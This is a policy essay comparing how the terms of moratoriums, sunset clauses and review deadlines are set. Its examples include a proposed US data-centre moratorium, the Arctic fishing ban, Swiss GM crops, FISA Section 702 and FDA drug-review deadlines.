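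One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress would therefore decide whether the conditions are met, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence, which the bill quotes, does not specify who decides. But a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next, so the list is best read as the sponsors' opening demand.

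If the bill passed, opponents of all new data centres could prolong the moratorium by blocking the laws that would end it, which 41 of the 100 senators can usually do. The bill requires quarterly reports on data centres' energy and water use, their noise and the jobs they create. It does not commission research on how to test AI products or protect workers, although those conditions could prolong the moratorium the most.

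Support grew after the November elections. A group of House Democrats again urged Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026), and the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Senator Raphael Warnock has proposed a different moratorium for Georgia, which would lift for individual projects that do not raise utility bills, cause pollution or depend on secret deals. A developer could meet most of these conditions by changing its own plans, without waiting for Congress to act on the future of work.

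### Sixteen years for the Arctic Ocean

No commercial fleet has fished the high seas around the North Pole, but melting sea ice is making them accessible. In 2015 the five countries with Arctic coasts agreed to keep their own boats out until there were fishing rules. They then negotiated a binding agreement with Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The ten parties signed it in October 2018, and it entered into force on 25 June 2021.

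The agreement bars commercial fishing for an initial 16 years, until June 2037, unless the parties first adopt rules to manage it. It then renews for five years at a time unless any party objects at least six months before a period ends. The agreement gives no reason for 16 years, which was a compromise between governments that wanted a longer commitment and those that wanted a shorter one. Scientists estimating how long their research would take would more likely have proposed a round number such as 15 or 20.

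The renewal rule may matter more than the 16-year term. The agreement renews automatically, but from 2037 a single government can end it by objecting, whereas lifting the whaling moratorium takes three quarters of the votes. The power to object probably made 16 years easier for countries with large fishing fleets to accept. A party can also leave at any time with six months' notice, so even the first 16 years depend on the parties' willingness to stay.

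The agreement gave governments two years to set up a joint research programme and three to adopt rules for exploratory fishing, and they had agreed on the framework for both by 2024. Scientists on an expedition that drifted across the Arctic in 2019 and 2020 found few fish in the central basin, so there may be little to catch for some time. A long moratorium therefore sacrifices little, since nobody has to give up an existing fishery. It also allows time for research, which is slow in a remote, ice-covered ocean.

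### Two years to write the rules for seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Companies may explore there, but commercial mining has been on hold pending rules known as the mining code. Under a 1994 agreement, the Authority's Council has two years to finish the rules once a member state tells the Authority that a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider an application and "provisionally approve" it under whatever rules exist.

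Industrial countries wanted this protection so that opponents could not prevent mining by never adopting a code. The two years cannot have come from an estimate of how long the code would take to write, because in 1994 nobody knew what it would contain or when a company would be ready to mine.

The Pacific island state of Nauru triggered the rule in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023. The Authority had already missed its target of 2020, and the pandemic had disrupted its meetings. After two years of negotiations, delegates still disagreed about environmental standards and how to share the revenue.

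The deadline forced governments to meet more often, but they had not agreed on a code when it passed. The Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without one and set a new target of 2025. It did not settle whether "provisionally approve" would oblige it to accept an application, and no company tested the question by submitting one.

The Authority's members had still not adopted the mining code by the end of their July 2025 meetings. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits, and The Metals Company had since applied to the United States, which has never joined the Authority. A country outside an agreement can therefore undo a time limit even if every member respects it.

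By July 2025, 38 governments supported a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban on seabed mining. That was less than a quarter of the International Seabed Authority's members, and its Assembly would need two thirds of the votes if it could not reach consensus. Most supporters want companies to wait until scientists understand the damage and effective rules exist. Fiji's prime minister instead proposed a fixed length in 2019, calling for a ten-year moratorium in Pacific countries' own waters to allow time for research.

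Ten years would allow scientists to survey more of the seabed, but mined areas take much longer to recover. Researchers who returned to the site of a 1979 mining test found the tracks still clearly visible after 44 years, although some animals had come back. No moratorium of a politically likely length would be long enough to show whether mined areas recover fully, so governments would have to decide how much lasting damage they will accept.

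Norway's pause on seabed mining licences in its own waters follows the electoral calendar. In December 2025 its government agreed, in a budget deal with smaller parties, to issue no licences during the parliamentary term that ends in 2029.

### Switzerland's five years that became twenty-five

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Nearly 56% voted in favour, with a majority in every canton. The moratorium allowed research, including field trials. Parliament has since extended it five times:

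| Decision | New end date | Main reason for more time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Wait for the results of a national research programme |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | Write rules for growing modified and ordinary crops side by side; public distrust |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | Little demand from farmers and consumers; no agreement on those rules |
| 2022 | End of 2025 | Decide how to regulate newer methods such as genome editing |
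| 2025 | End of 2030 | Finish a separate law on those methods |

Only the first extension depended on unfinished research. The government had commissioned the programme soon after the vote, with a budget of 12 million francs, but the projects did not start until 2007. The final report came out in August 2012, almost seven years after the vote. The original five years were too short for the research meant to inform the next decision, and officials could have seen this when they set the programme's timetable.

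The researchers used the time to carry out about 30 projects, including field trials of modified wheat, even though vandals damaged one trial in 2008. They found no harm to health or the environment that was specific to genetic modification. They also found that the crops then available would bring Swiss farmers only modest economic benefits.

Parliament extended the moratorium again a few months later. This may have been rational. If farmers gain little from the crops and many shoppers object to them, little is lost by waiting, even when the crops are safe. But safety research could not settle such a disagreement, and it would have been more candid to say in 2005 that a reassuring result might not end the moratorium.

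The moratorium's later end dates appear to follow Switzerland's farm budget, which is set for four years at a time. The dates of 2017, 2021 and 2025 match the ends of three budget periods. Legislators used some of this time to consider rules for growing the two kinds of crop side by side, but rejected the government's proposal.

Parliament had asked the government to draft a law by mid-2024 on plants edited without adding foreign genes, but the government did not publish a draft for consultation until April 2025. The latest extension gives parliament until the end of 2030 to pass it. Opponents can force a national vote on any new Swiss law by collecting 50,000 signatures, so the timetable must also allow time for a referendum.

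## Setting the expiry date of a law

Switzerland's parliament had to legislate each time it wanted to extend its moratorium on genetically modified crops. A legislature must do the same to keep a law with a sunset clause. In the United States, each renewal normally requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

Sunset clauses are much older than their name, which dates from the 1970s. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal. Thomas Jefferson proposed a term with a clearer basis than most later ones. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that no generation may bind the next, so every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. He had calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive on any day would be dead in 18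 years and eight months, and he rounded up. With today's longer lives, the same method would give more than 30 years. Madison objected that generations do not end on a particular date and that each expiry would bring lobbying and instability.

### What a longer or shorter term changes

The table compares four terms for a law that its supporters want to keep for 30 years. It assumes that they renew it only when each term expires.

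| Term | Renewals needed in 30 years | Part of each term in which a three-year project can start and still finish in time | Value of one term compared with a permanent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29 | None | 5% |
| 3 years | 9 | First day only | 14% |
| 5 years | 5 | 40% | 23% |
| 10 years | 2 | 70% | 40% |

The last column builds on a formula from Gersen. If a law is worth v this year to the people who benefit, and each later year is worth δ times the year before, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ). A law that lasts n years is worth 1 − δⁿ of that. The table uses δ = 0.95. An industry should therefore pay much less in lobbying and campaign donations for a three-year tax break than for a permanent one, but it has to pay again at every renewal.

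A law's term also affects when opponents fight it. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to seek repeal in its second year, because blocking renewal in the third is easier. Gersen expects both sides to fight over a ten-year law at first as if it were permanent.

Investors care about the time remaining rather than the original term. A ten-year law with one year left deters a three-year project as much as a new one-year law does. Expiring tax credits slowed the construction of American wind farms in this way. Legislators can reduce the problem by renewing a law two or three years before it expires, though they rarely do.

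A shorter term lets legislators use new information sooner. The legal scholar Frank Fagan concluded that terms should be shorter when a field is more uncertain or changes faster, as long as the benefit outweighs the burden of reviewing and passing the law again. This helps a drafter decide whether to shorten or lengthen a term, but not by how much. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that a law should ideally expire when it starts to do more harm than good, a date legislators can hardly know when they pass it.

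A short term can also distort the evidence of a law's effects. People may rush to use a tax break before it expires, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. Firms may put off a costly change if they expect the rule requiring it to lapse. Gersen points out that legislators could then extend laws they should drop and drop laws they should extend. He expects sunset clauses to work better when the evidence comes from outside the law, for example from scientific research. Legislators can then base the term on the research timetable. If the evidence is how people respond to the law, the term has to be long enough for them to take the law seriously.

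### Gersen's case for temporary laws and Kysar's reply

Gersen wants temporary laws to be the normal response to newly recognised risks. After a terrorist attack, for example, people tend to overestimate the chance of another one, and Congress will act whether or not it has good evidence. A sunset clause lets Congress act at once and reconsider when people are calmer. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest if they must return for a renewal, because legislators can punish them for misleading Congress the first time.

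Kysar replies that people also underreact to risks, especially familiar ones, as the long fights over lead, asbestos and cigarettes showed. She thinks repeated dealings between legislators and lobbyists are just as likely to make the legislators serve the lobbyists. She also argues that Congress can always repeal a permanent law. Her example is the ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008. But the repeal took 15 years, longer than most sunset terms, so the example supports Gersen's argument at least as much as hers.

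Her evidence on lobbying is stronger, though partly anecdotal. One lobbyist described telling clients that they would be lucky to get six months, then negotiating a year and looking like a hero. A member of Congress, asked why Congress did not make such tax breaks permanent, said "I'd lose all my friends!" Legal limits on campaign donations give legislators another reason to keep the breaks temporary, because they can collect more in several rounds than in one. When President Obama proposed making the tax credit for research permanent, after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead.

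Gersen concedes that legislators often ignore what they learn. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. But renewal isn't automatic, since Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire. Gersen and Kysar disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Kysar's objection to temporary laws is weakest for emergencies and experiments, where Gersen's case is strongest. Neither works out how long such a law should last.

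### Ten years to fit the budget

Many American tax laws have expiry dates to avoid objections under a Senate budget rule. Congress plans taxes and spending over a budget window, now usually ten years. The Senate can pass some budget bills by a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule any senator can object to a provision that would increase the deficit after the window ends. Overriding the objection takes 60 of the 100 votes.

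President George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 passed the Senate with 58 votes, short of the 60 needed to let them run past the budget window. A Senate draft ended them on the last day of that window, 30 September 2011. The final act ended them nine months earlier, on 31 December 2010, which helped keep the cost within the $1.35 trillion that the budget allowed. Neither date was based on an estimate of how long the country would need lower taxes. As written, the act abolished the tax on inherited estates only for people who died in 2010, and the old tax was to return for deaths from 1 January 2011. Congress extended the cuts for two years in December 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013.

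The ten-year window is a political choice. Kysar notes that Republicans switched between five and ten years when it suited them. The window also encouraged lawmakers to set more expiry dates. A 2010 congressional list contained 251 tax provisions due to expire by 2020, compared with fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s.

Supporters of temporary laws argue that expiry dates make Congress account for costs more honestly. A permanent tax cut gets one cost estimate, which covers only the years in the budget window, whereas a temporary cut gets a new estimate at every renewal. Kysar answers that this works only if Congress counts a renewal as a new cost, which it doesn't have to do.

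The 2017 tax cuts support her argument. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives the act's projected ten-year cost as $1.5 trillion with its expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Many of the cuts were due to end in December 2025. When Congress made most of them permanent that year, the Senate measured the cost against a baseline that assumed they would continue anyway, so renewing them appeared to cost almost nothing. The Senate's estimates therefore left out the cost of continuing the cuts in both 2017 and 2025. A ten-year term in an American budget bill, such as the freeze on state AI laws proposed in 2025, may have been chosen to match the ten-year budget window.

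### What the studies measured

In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied bills in the 2007–2008 Congress and concluded that a sunset clause makes a bill more likely to pass. Such data are hard to interpret because legislators choose which bills get a clause, and they may add one mainly to bills that are already likely to pass, or to bills that are unlikely to.

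Underhill and Ayres avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In autumn 2019 they showed each of 1,639 American adults one of 18 versions of a proposed law, so about 90 people read each version. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Its content was liberal, conservative or neutral, and it had no sunset clause, a standard one that ended the law in 2025, or one that depended on an evaluation.

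Sunset clauses did not increase support for laws overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. If legislators behaved the same way, sunset clauses would gradually favour conservative policies. But legislators may well behave differently, because they bargain over many bills at once and know who is likely to control the next Congress. The result also depends on comparing subgroups in a single survey, and the explanations for it are presented as hypotheses.

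Some US state laws set expiry dates for whole agencies, so that legislators must review an agency to keep it. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and about half the states followed within a few years. *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, compares states with and without such laws, using about 60 years of data. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, income per person was on average about 27%, or $9,000, higher within ten years of adoption.

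This estimate is too large to take at face value. American income per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so a sunset law would have had to more than double a state's growth for a decade. The estimate shrank noticeably when the researchers excluded states without a close match, and some groups of states showed losses. The finding that gains tapered off after about five years is more believable. Perhaps the first reviews remove the most wasteful programmes, and agencies then learn how to survive. If so, a legislature could set a short first term and longer ones afterwards. Quandt instead recommends recurring, intensive reviews with a real threat of closure.

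Texas reports much smaller benefits. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and legislators adopted three quarters of its proposed changes to laws and funding, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun*. The expected savings are $135 million over five years, or about one dollar in every 100,000 that the Texas economy produces. Better rules could benefit the economy by more than they save the state budget, but hardly by enough to explain a 27% rise in income.

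None of these studies compares different lengths. The experiment varied the type of clause, and the state study compared having a sunset law with not having one. States review their agencies on different cycles, so researchers could try to compare cycle lengths.

### Standard cycles of 12, ten and three years

Some governments have chosen one term for a whole class of rules or agencies. Texas normally reviews an agency every 12 years. Its legislature meets in regular session only every other year, so a 12-year cycle spans six sessions, while an odd number of years would put some reviews in years without one. A long cycle also keeps the workload manageable. The state's sunset commission can review 78 bodies in 12 years at a rate of 13 every two years, and reviewing them all in four years would require three times the staff or much less thorough reviews. But neither reason explains why Texas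 chose 12 years rather than ten or 14.

Australia's ten-year term for regulations seems to follow precedent. Victoria adopted ten years in the 1980s, and a federal advisory council recommended the same term in 1992, eleven years before the national law. New South Wales had meanwhile chosen five years. A single term creates peaks in the workload, because rules registered together expire together. The federal parliament changed the law in 2012 to spread out the reviews and let officials examine related rules at the same time.

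An American copyright act of 1998 bans people from breaking the digital locks on films, software and other works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, for example to let people repair a device. Each exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it. Devices change quickly, which favours a short term, but the act includes no explanation of why the term is three years.

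Before the 2018 round, people who relied on an exemption had to prove their case from the beginning every three years. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress declined to renew the exemption that let owners unlock new mobile phones to change networks, and Congress had to restore it in 2014. Since 2018, the US Copyright Office has recommended renewing exemptions on the basis of a short declaration if nobody presents a serious objection. Exemptions are still reviewed every three years, but each renewal takes much less work. Other governments could try simplifying renewal in this way before they decide that a term is too short.

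### Section 702: from six years to ten days

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without individual warrants. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for the Americans' messages.

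| When Congress acted | New expiry date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | Four and a half years |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | Five years |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | 19 days |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Almost six years |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | 16 weeks |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Two years |
| April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Ten days |
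| Before the new date | 12 June 2026 | Six weeks |

House leaders proposed a five-year term in 2024 but agreed to two years after 19 Republicans blocked the bill. The shorter term gave the holdouts another chance to change the law soon after the presidential election.

The 2024 act's expiry date left little time to collect evidence. The act wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law, and 2025 was the only full calendar year under those rules before the act expired. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). One full year of data can't show whether the rise from 2024 to 2025 is a trend.

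*Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the House rejected both an 18-month renewal of FISA Section 702 without changes and a five-year renewal with some changes. Congress then extended the authorities by ten days, which was enough time to count votes but not to hold an inquiry. The next extension, of six weeks, did not settle the matter either.

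By June, the argument was partly about other issues. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting head of the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to support any extension while he was in line for the job. Trump wanted to link the renewal to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). The privacy group EPIC blamed Republican leaders for not allowing floor votes on reforms (EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). Every side could use each new deadline to bargain, but none of the deadlines allowed time for a better review.

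Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. A special court approves the surveillance for a year at a time, and its approval remains valid even if the law expires. The court last gave approval on 17 March, so the agencies can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. The court upheld this kind of arrangement in 2008, when Yahoo refused to hand over data during an earlier gap in the law. The rule prevents a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also meant that the June lapse had little immediate effect. Anyone judging a sunset clause should therefore check whether permits or orders issued under the law remain valid after it expires.

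In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the surveillance law. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. One plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. More than 25 civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. They have a point, since legislators who disliked the surveillance terms could oppose them only by voting against the whole bill.

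### Short extensions of the cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with each other and the government. It was due to expire after almost ten years, on 30 September 2025, the last day of the government's financial year. When Congress failed to agree on a budget, the act lapsed along with the government's funding.

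Congress has since extended the act through temporary funding bills, so its expiry dates follow the budget calendar. One extension ran until the end of September 2026, and the next only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). By November the act had lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

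The obstacle is a political dispute rather than a shortage of evidence about the act. The White House and industry both want a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on free speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Short extensions preserve his leverage because supporters need a new deal every few months.

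Short renewals also make the act harder to judge. A company deciding whether to build a system for sharing threats may not know if its legal protection will last through the winter. If companies hold back, reviewers will later find less sharing and may blame the act rather than the uncertainty. A cybersecurity executive quoted in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) called short renewals "counterproductive".

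Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). That would repeat the original term of about ten years and give companies time to invest, but the threats could change greatly before the next required vote. Congress could combine the long term with a published review after three or four years, which would supply evidence without putting the protections at risk.

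A short extension can help when legislators have nearly finished. When sections of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress extended them twice, by about five weeks each time, and then renewed most of them with amendments in March 2006. Both houses had already passed their own renewal bills, and the remaining disagreements were about the surveillance powers themselves. Before granting a short extension, legislators should be able to name the remaining steps and say why they could not finish them by the original date.

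## Setting the deadline for a regulator's review

Unlike legislators, who can vote to give themselves more time, a regulator reviewing a new product usually works to a deadline that someone else set, while a company waits for the decision.

How demanding such a deadline is depends partly on how the clock runs. The drafter has to decide what starts it, what stops it, what silence means and what lateness costs, and governments that want access to AI models before release face the same choices. Four existing clocks differ on all of these points:

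| Clock | What starts it | What stops or extends it | If nobody acts in time | What lateness costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel drug in the US: 6 or 10 months | The 60th day after the application arrives | A major amendment by the company | The drug stays off the market | The regulator misses a target it agreed with industry |
| Merger notice in the US: 30 days | The companies' filings | A request for more information | The companies may merge | The government has to sue after the merger instead of before it |
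| New chemical in the US: 90 days | The company's notice | An extension, or a suspension the company agrees to | Since 2016, the chemical stays off the market | The regulator owes the company its fee back |
| Software flaw found by Google's Project Zero: 90 days | The report to the software's maker | A short grace period if a repair is nearly ready | Project Zero publishes the flaw | Users are exposed until the repair arrives |

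### How drug companies bought a deadline

In the late 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2013). The FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million on average. The agency said it had too few scientists to go faster, and had long asked Congress for permission to charge fees. Companies had resisted because they feared the money would go to the Treasury instead of the FDA.

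In 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, worked out a deal in which drug companies would pay fees on top of the FDA's public funding, and the FDA would commit to target review times. It promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months. The target was six months for priority applications, which cover drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments.

After Congress renewed the programme in 1997, the standard target fell to ten months. In 2012 the negotiators kept that target but changed when the period starts, which for novel drugs is now 60 days after the application arrives. A company therefore waits about 12 months for a standard decision on a novel drug, as it did under the first deal.

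The two sides set these lengths by bargaining. The FDA had estimated the cost of each month of delay, but there seems to have been no matching estimate of how many months a sound review needs. The two sides still negotiate the text together every five years. According to the FDA (2026), consumer groups received an overview of the latest deal at a meeting on 20 April 2026, after it had been reached. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the deal keeps the review targets unchanged for fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

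No law compels the FDA to meet its targets, but it has good reason not to disappoint the companies that pay its fees. Those fees lapse unless Congress renews them, and by fiscal 2013 they supplied 62% of the budget of the agency's human drugs programme.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. However, the deadline came with extra funding. The FDA had 1,277 full-time staff reviewing new drugs in 1992 and 2,503 in 2004, and the extra reviewers would have shortened the wait even without a deadline.

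The FDA met nearly all its targets for novel products in 2025 (Silverman and Pham, 2026, *It's About Time*), though an analysis by the bank RBC found that it missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter, up from an average of 4% (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*). To meet a target, the FDA has to reach a decision on time, and that decision may be a refusal. In the first round, it approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard applications filed in fiscal 2024. After a refusal, a company can correct the problems and apply again, which sets a new deadline for the FDA.

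### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The timing of approvals is the clearest sign that the deadline itself changed the FDA's behaviour. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on 1,034 novel drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Under the six-month target, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

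The peak for standard drugs came in month 12 under the first deal and moved to month 10 when the target did. Drugs submitted before 1993 show no such peaks. More staff could have made every month busier, but are unlikely to have produced a peak that moved with the deadline.

It is harder to establish whether these last-minute approvals are less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared novel drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. They had 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would stop selling at least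 one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet.

The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines, 15% later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

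The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Correcting for a few missing warnings cut the ratio between the groups from nearly 5 down to 3, so the size of the effect was never very certain.

The 2012 study repeated the analysis with 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease each drug treats, its novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 1.5 to 32 times the odds based on the study's standard error.

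Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the safety problems arise in the last weeks of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether the last weeks of review caused the safety problems.

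In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the finding. They argue that the 2012 study left out obvious alternative explanations and used a dataset with several clear errors. In their own analysis, the link is neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli is the FDA economist who answered the 2008 study, so each side was defending a position it had already taken in public.

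An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more problems after approval. If so, drugs approved after the deadline should cause more problems too. The comparison group includes those drugs, but it also includes easy drugs approved early, which could mask the late drugs' problems. It would be better to compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved shortly after it, although there are few of the latter.

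Evidence from a different kind of deadline supports the rushing explanation. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. December accounts for 15% of US approvals, about twice the average for the other months, according to the American Economic Association. Drugs approved during the surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. This pattern is harder to explain by the kind of drug involved, because a drug's difficulty has little to do with the calendar.

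### Whether a longer review would be safer

These studies compare drugs approved at different points under a deadline, not the results of longer and shorter deadlines, so none of them shows that a 12-month deadline is safer than a ten-month one. When the standard target changed in 1997, the rush moved with it, and adding two months for every drug might only move it again. The holiday surges suggest that officials would hurry before some dates even without an official deadline.

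Extra time probably helps most with the few applications still in doubt near the deadline. Under the deal proposed in 2026, for example, if inspectors find problems at a factory, the FDA could meet the company to discuss its response and extend the deadline once, by three months (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). This would give the FDA an alternative to refusing a drug or approving it in a hurry, and the company would know the longest delay it could face.

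Slower reviews also harm patients who would benefit from the drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Anyone using their finding to argue for a longer deadline would have to weigh the safety gained against the treatment lost, as in the calculation of how long to wait for a risky product.

The 2012 change is a more direct test of length, because it gave reviewers two more months for novel drugs without changing the official target. Researchers could check whether drugs approved near the deadline were safer after the change. They would have to allow for newer drugs having had less time to show problems.

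The FDA is now trying much shorter reviews through its national priority vouchers, which promise selected companies a decision in one or two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called this timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*). The FDA lets its staff extend a review as needed, and they seem to have done so. Singh (2026), in *FDA Shows Caution, Delays Trump-Backed Fast-Track Drugs Over Risks*, describes a Reuters report that the agency delayed several of these reviews after its scientists raised concerns about safety, effectiveness and trial data. A two-month target that staff can extend when scientists object is much less dangerous than a firm one, but companies can't rely on it as much.

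### Thirty days for mergers, ninety for chemicals

Congress set two shorter review periods in 1976. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. Previously, companies could merge before the government had time to sue, and courts might then spend years trying to separate businesses that had already combined their factories and staff.

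The wait is 15 days instead of 30 for a cash tender offer, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Officials have to answer the same questions about competition in both cases, so the review does not need less time. The wait is shorter because delay does more damage to a tender offer, by giving the target's managers time to organise a defence.

A 30-day deadline can work for the first review of a merger because officials only have to decide whether the merger deserves a closer look. They ask for more information in about 2% of cases. The companies must then supply it and wait another 30 days, and a full investigation often takes most of a year. When officials need slightly longer for the first review, companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, which gives officials a second 30 days and may spare the companies a full investigation.

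If officials say nothing, the companies may merge. The government can still sue later, but it loses the advantage the act was meant to give it. Allowing mergers by default is tolerable here because most are harmless and officials can quickly pick out the worrying ones.

The Toxic Substances Control Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to examine a new chemical, with up to 90 more if it had a good reason. Here too, inaction originally counted as approval, and the company could start production once the review period ended. In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so the EPA must now make a finding on the chemical's risks before anyone may manufacture it.

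Congress kept the 90-day deadline even though officials, who had previously needed to pick out suspicious chemicals, now had to reach a judgement on every one. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the EPA typically met the deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. Such lateness would have been less visible under the old law, because a chemical could go ahead as soon as the time ran out.

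If the EPA misses the deadline, the law requires it to refund the company's fee. But the company can agree to suspend the review period, and a company that needs the EPA's approval has little reason to refuse if officials ask. Because the EPA can avoid the refund this way, the penalty won't change its behavior much.

Borst (2025) reports in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that the EPA blamed the delays on shortages of staff and money, while the auditors blamed the lack of a standardised review process. Both could be true. If better procedures could bring most reviews under 90 days, that deadline is defensible; otherwise, Congress should provide more staff or a longer period.

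Late reviews can also make people less safe. Manufacturers told GAO auditors that delays had harmed relations with customers and kept products off the market. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* points out that chemicals already on sale then face less competition, even from new ones that might be safer.

The EPA has recently sped up its reviews. An official told Bloomberg Law that staff were completing more than 50 risk assessments a month, partly because they had changed how they handle low-volume chemicals, which have a 30-day deadline. She said the assessments still protected health and the environment. Environmental groups had accused the first Trump administration of pushing staff to approve chemicals so fast that the reviews were little more than a rubber stamp. Judging whether 90 days is long enough would therefore require checking the quality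 of the decisions, as researchers have tried to do for drugs, as well as the share of reviews finished on time.

### Why agencies miss so many deadlines

Agencies are normally late, though the EPA's record on chemicals is worse than most. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) reports that US agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress, over half of those in its data for 1995 to 2014. In one extreme case, the government put off full enforcement of a 2005 law on secure identity cards until May 2025, 17 years after the first deadline.

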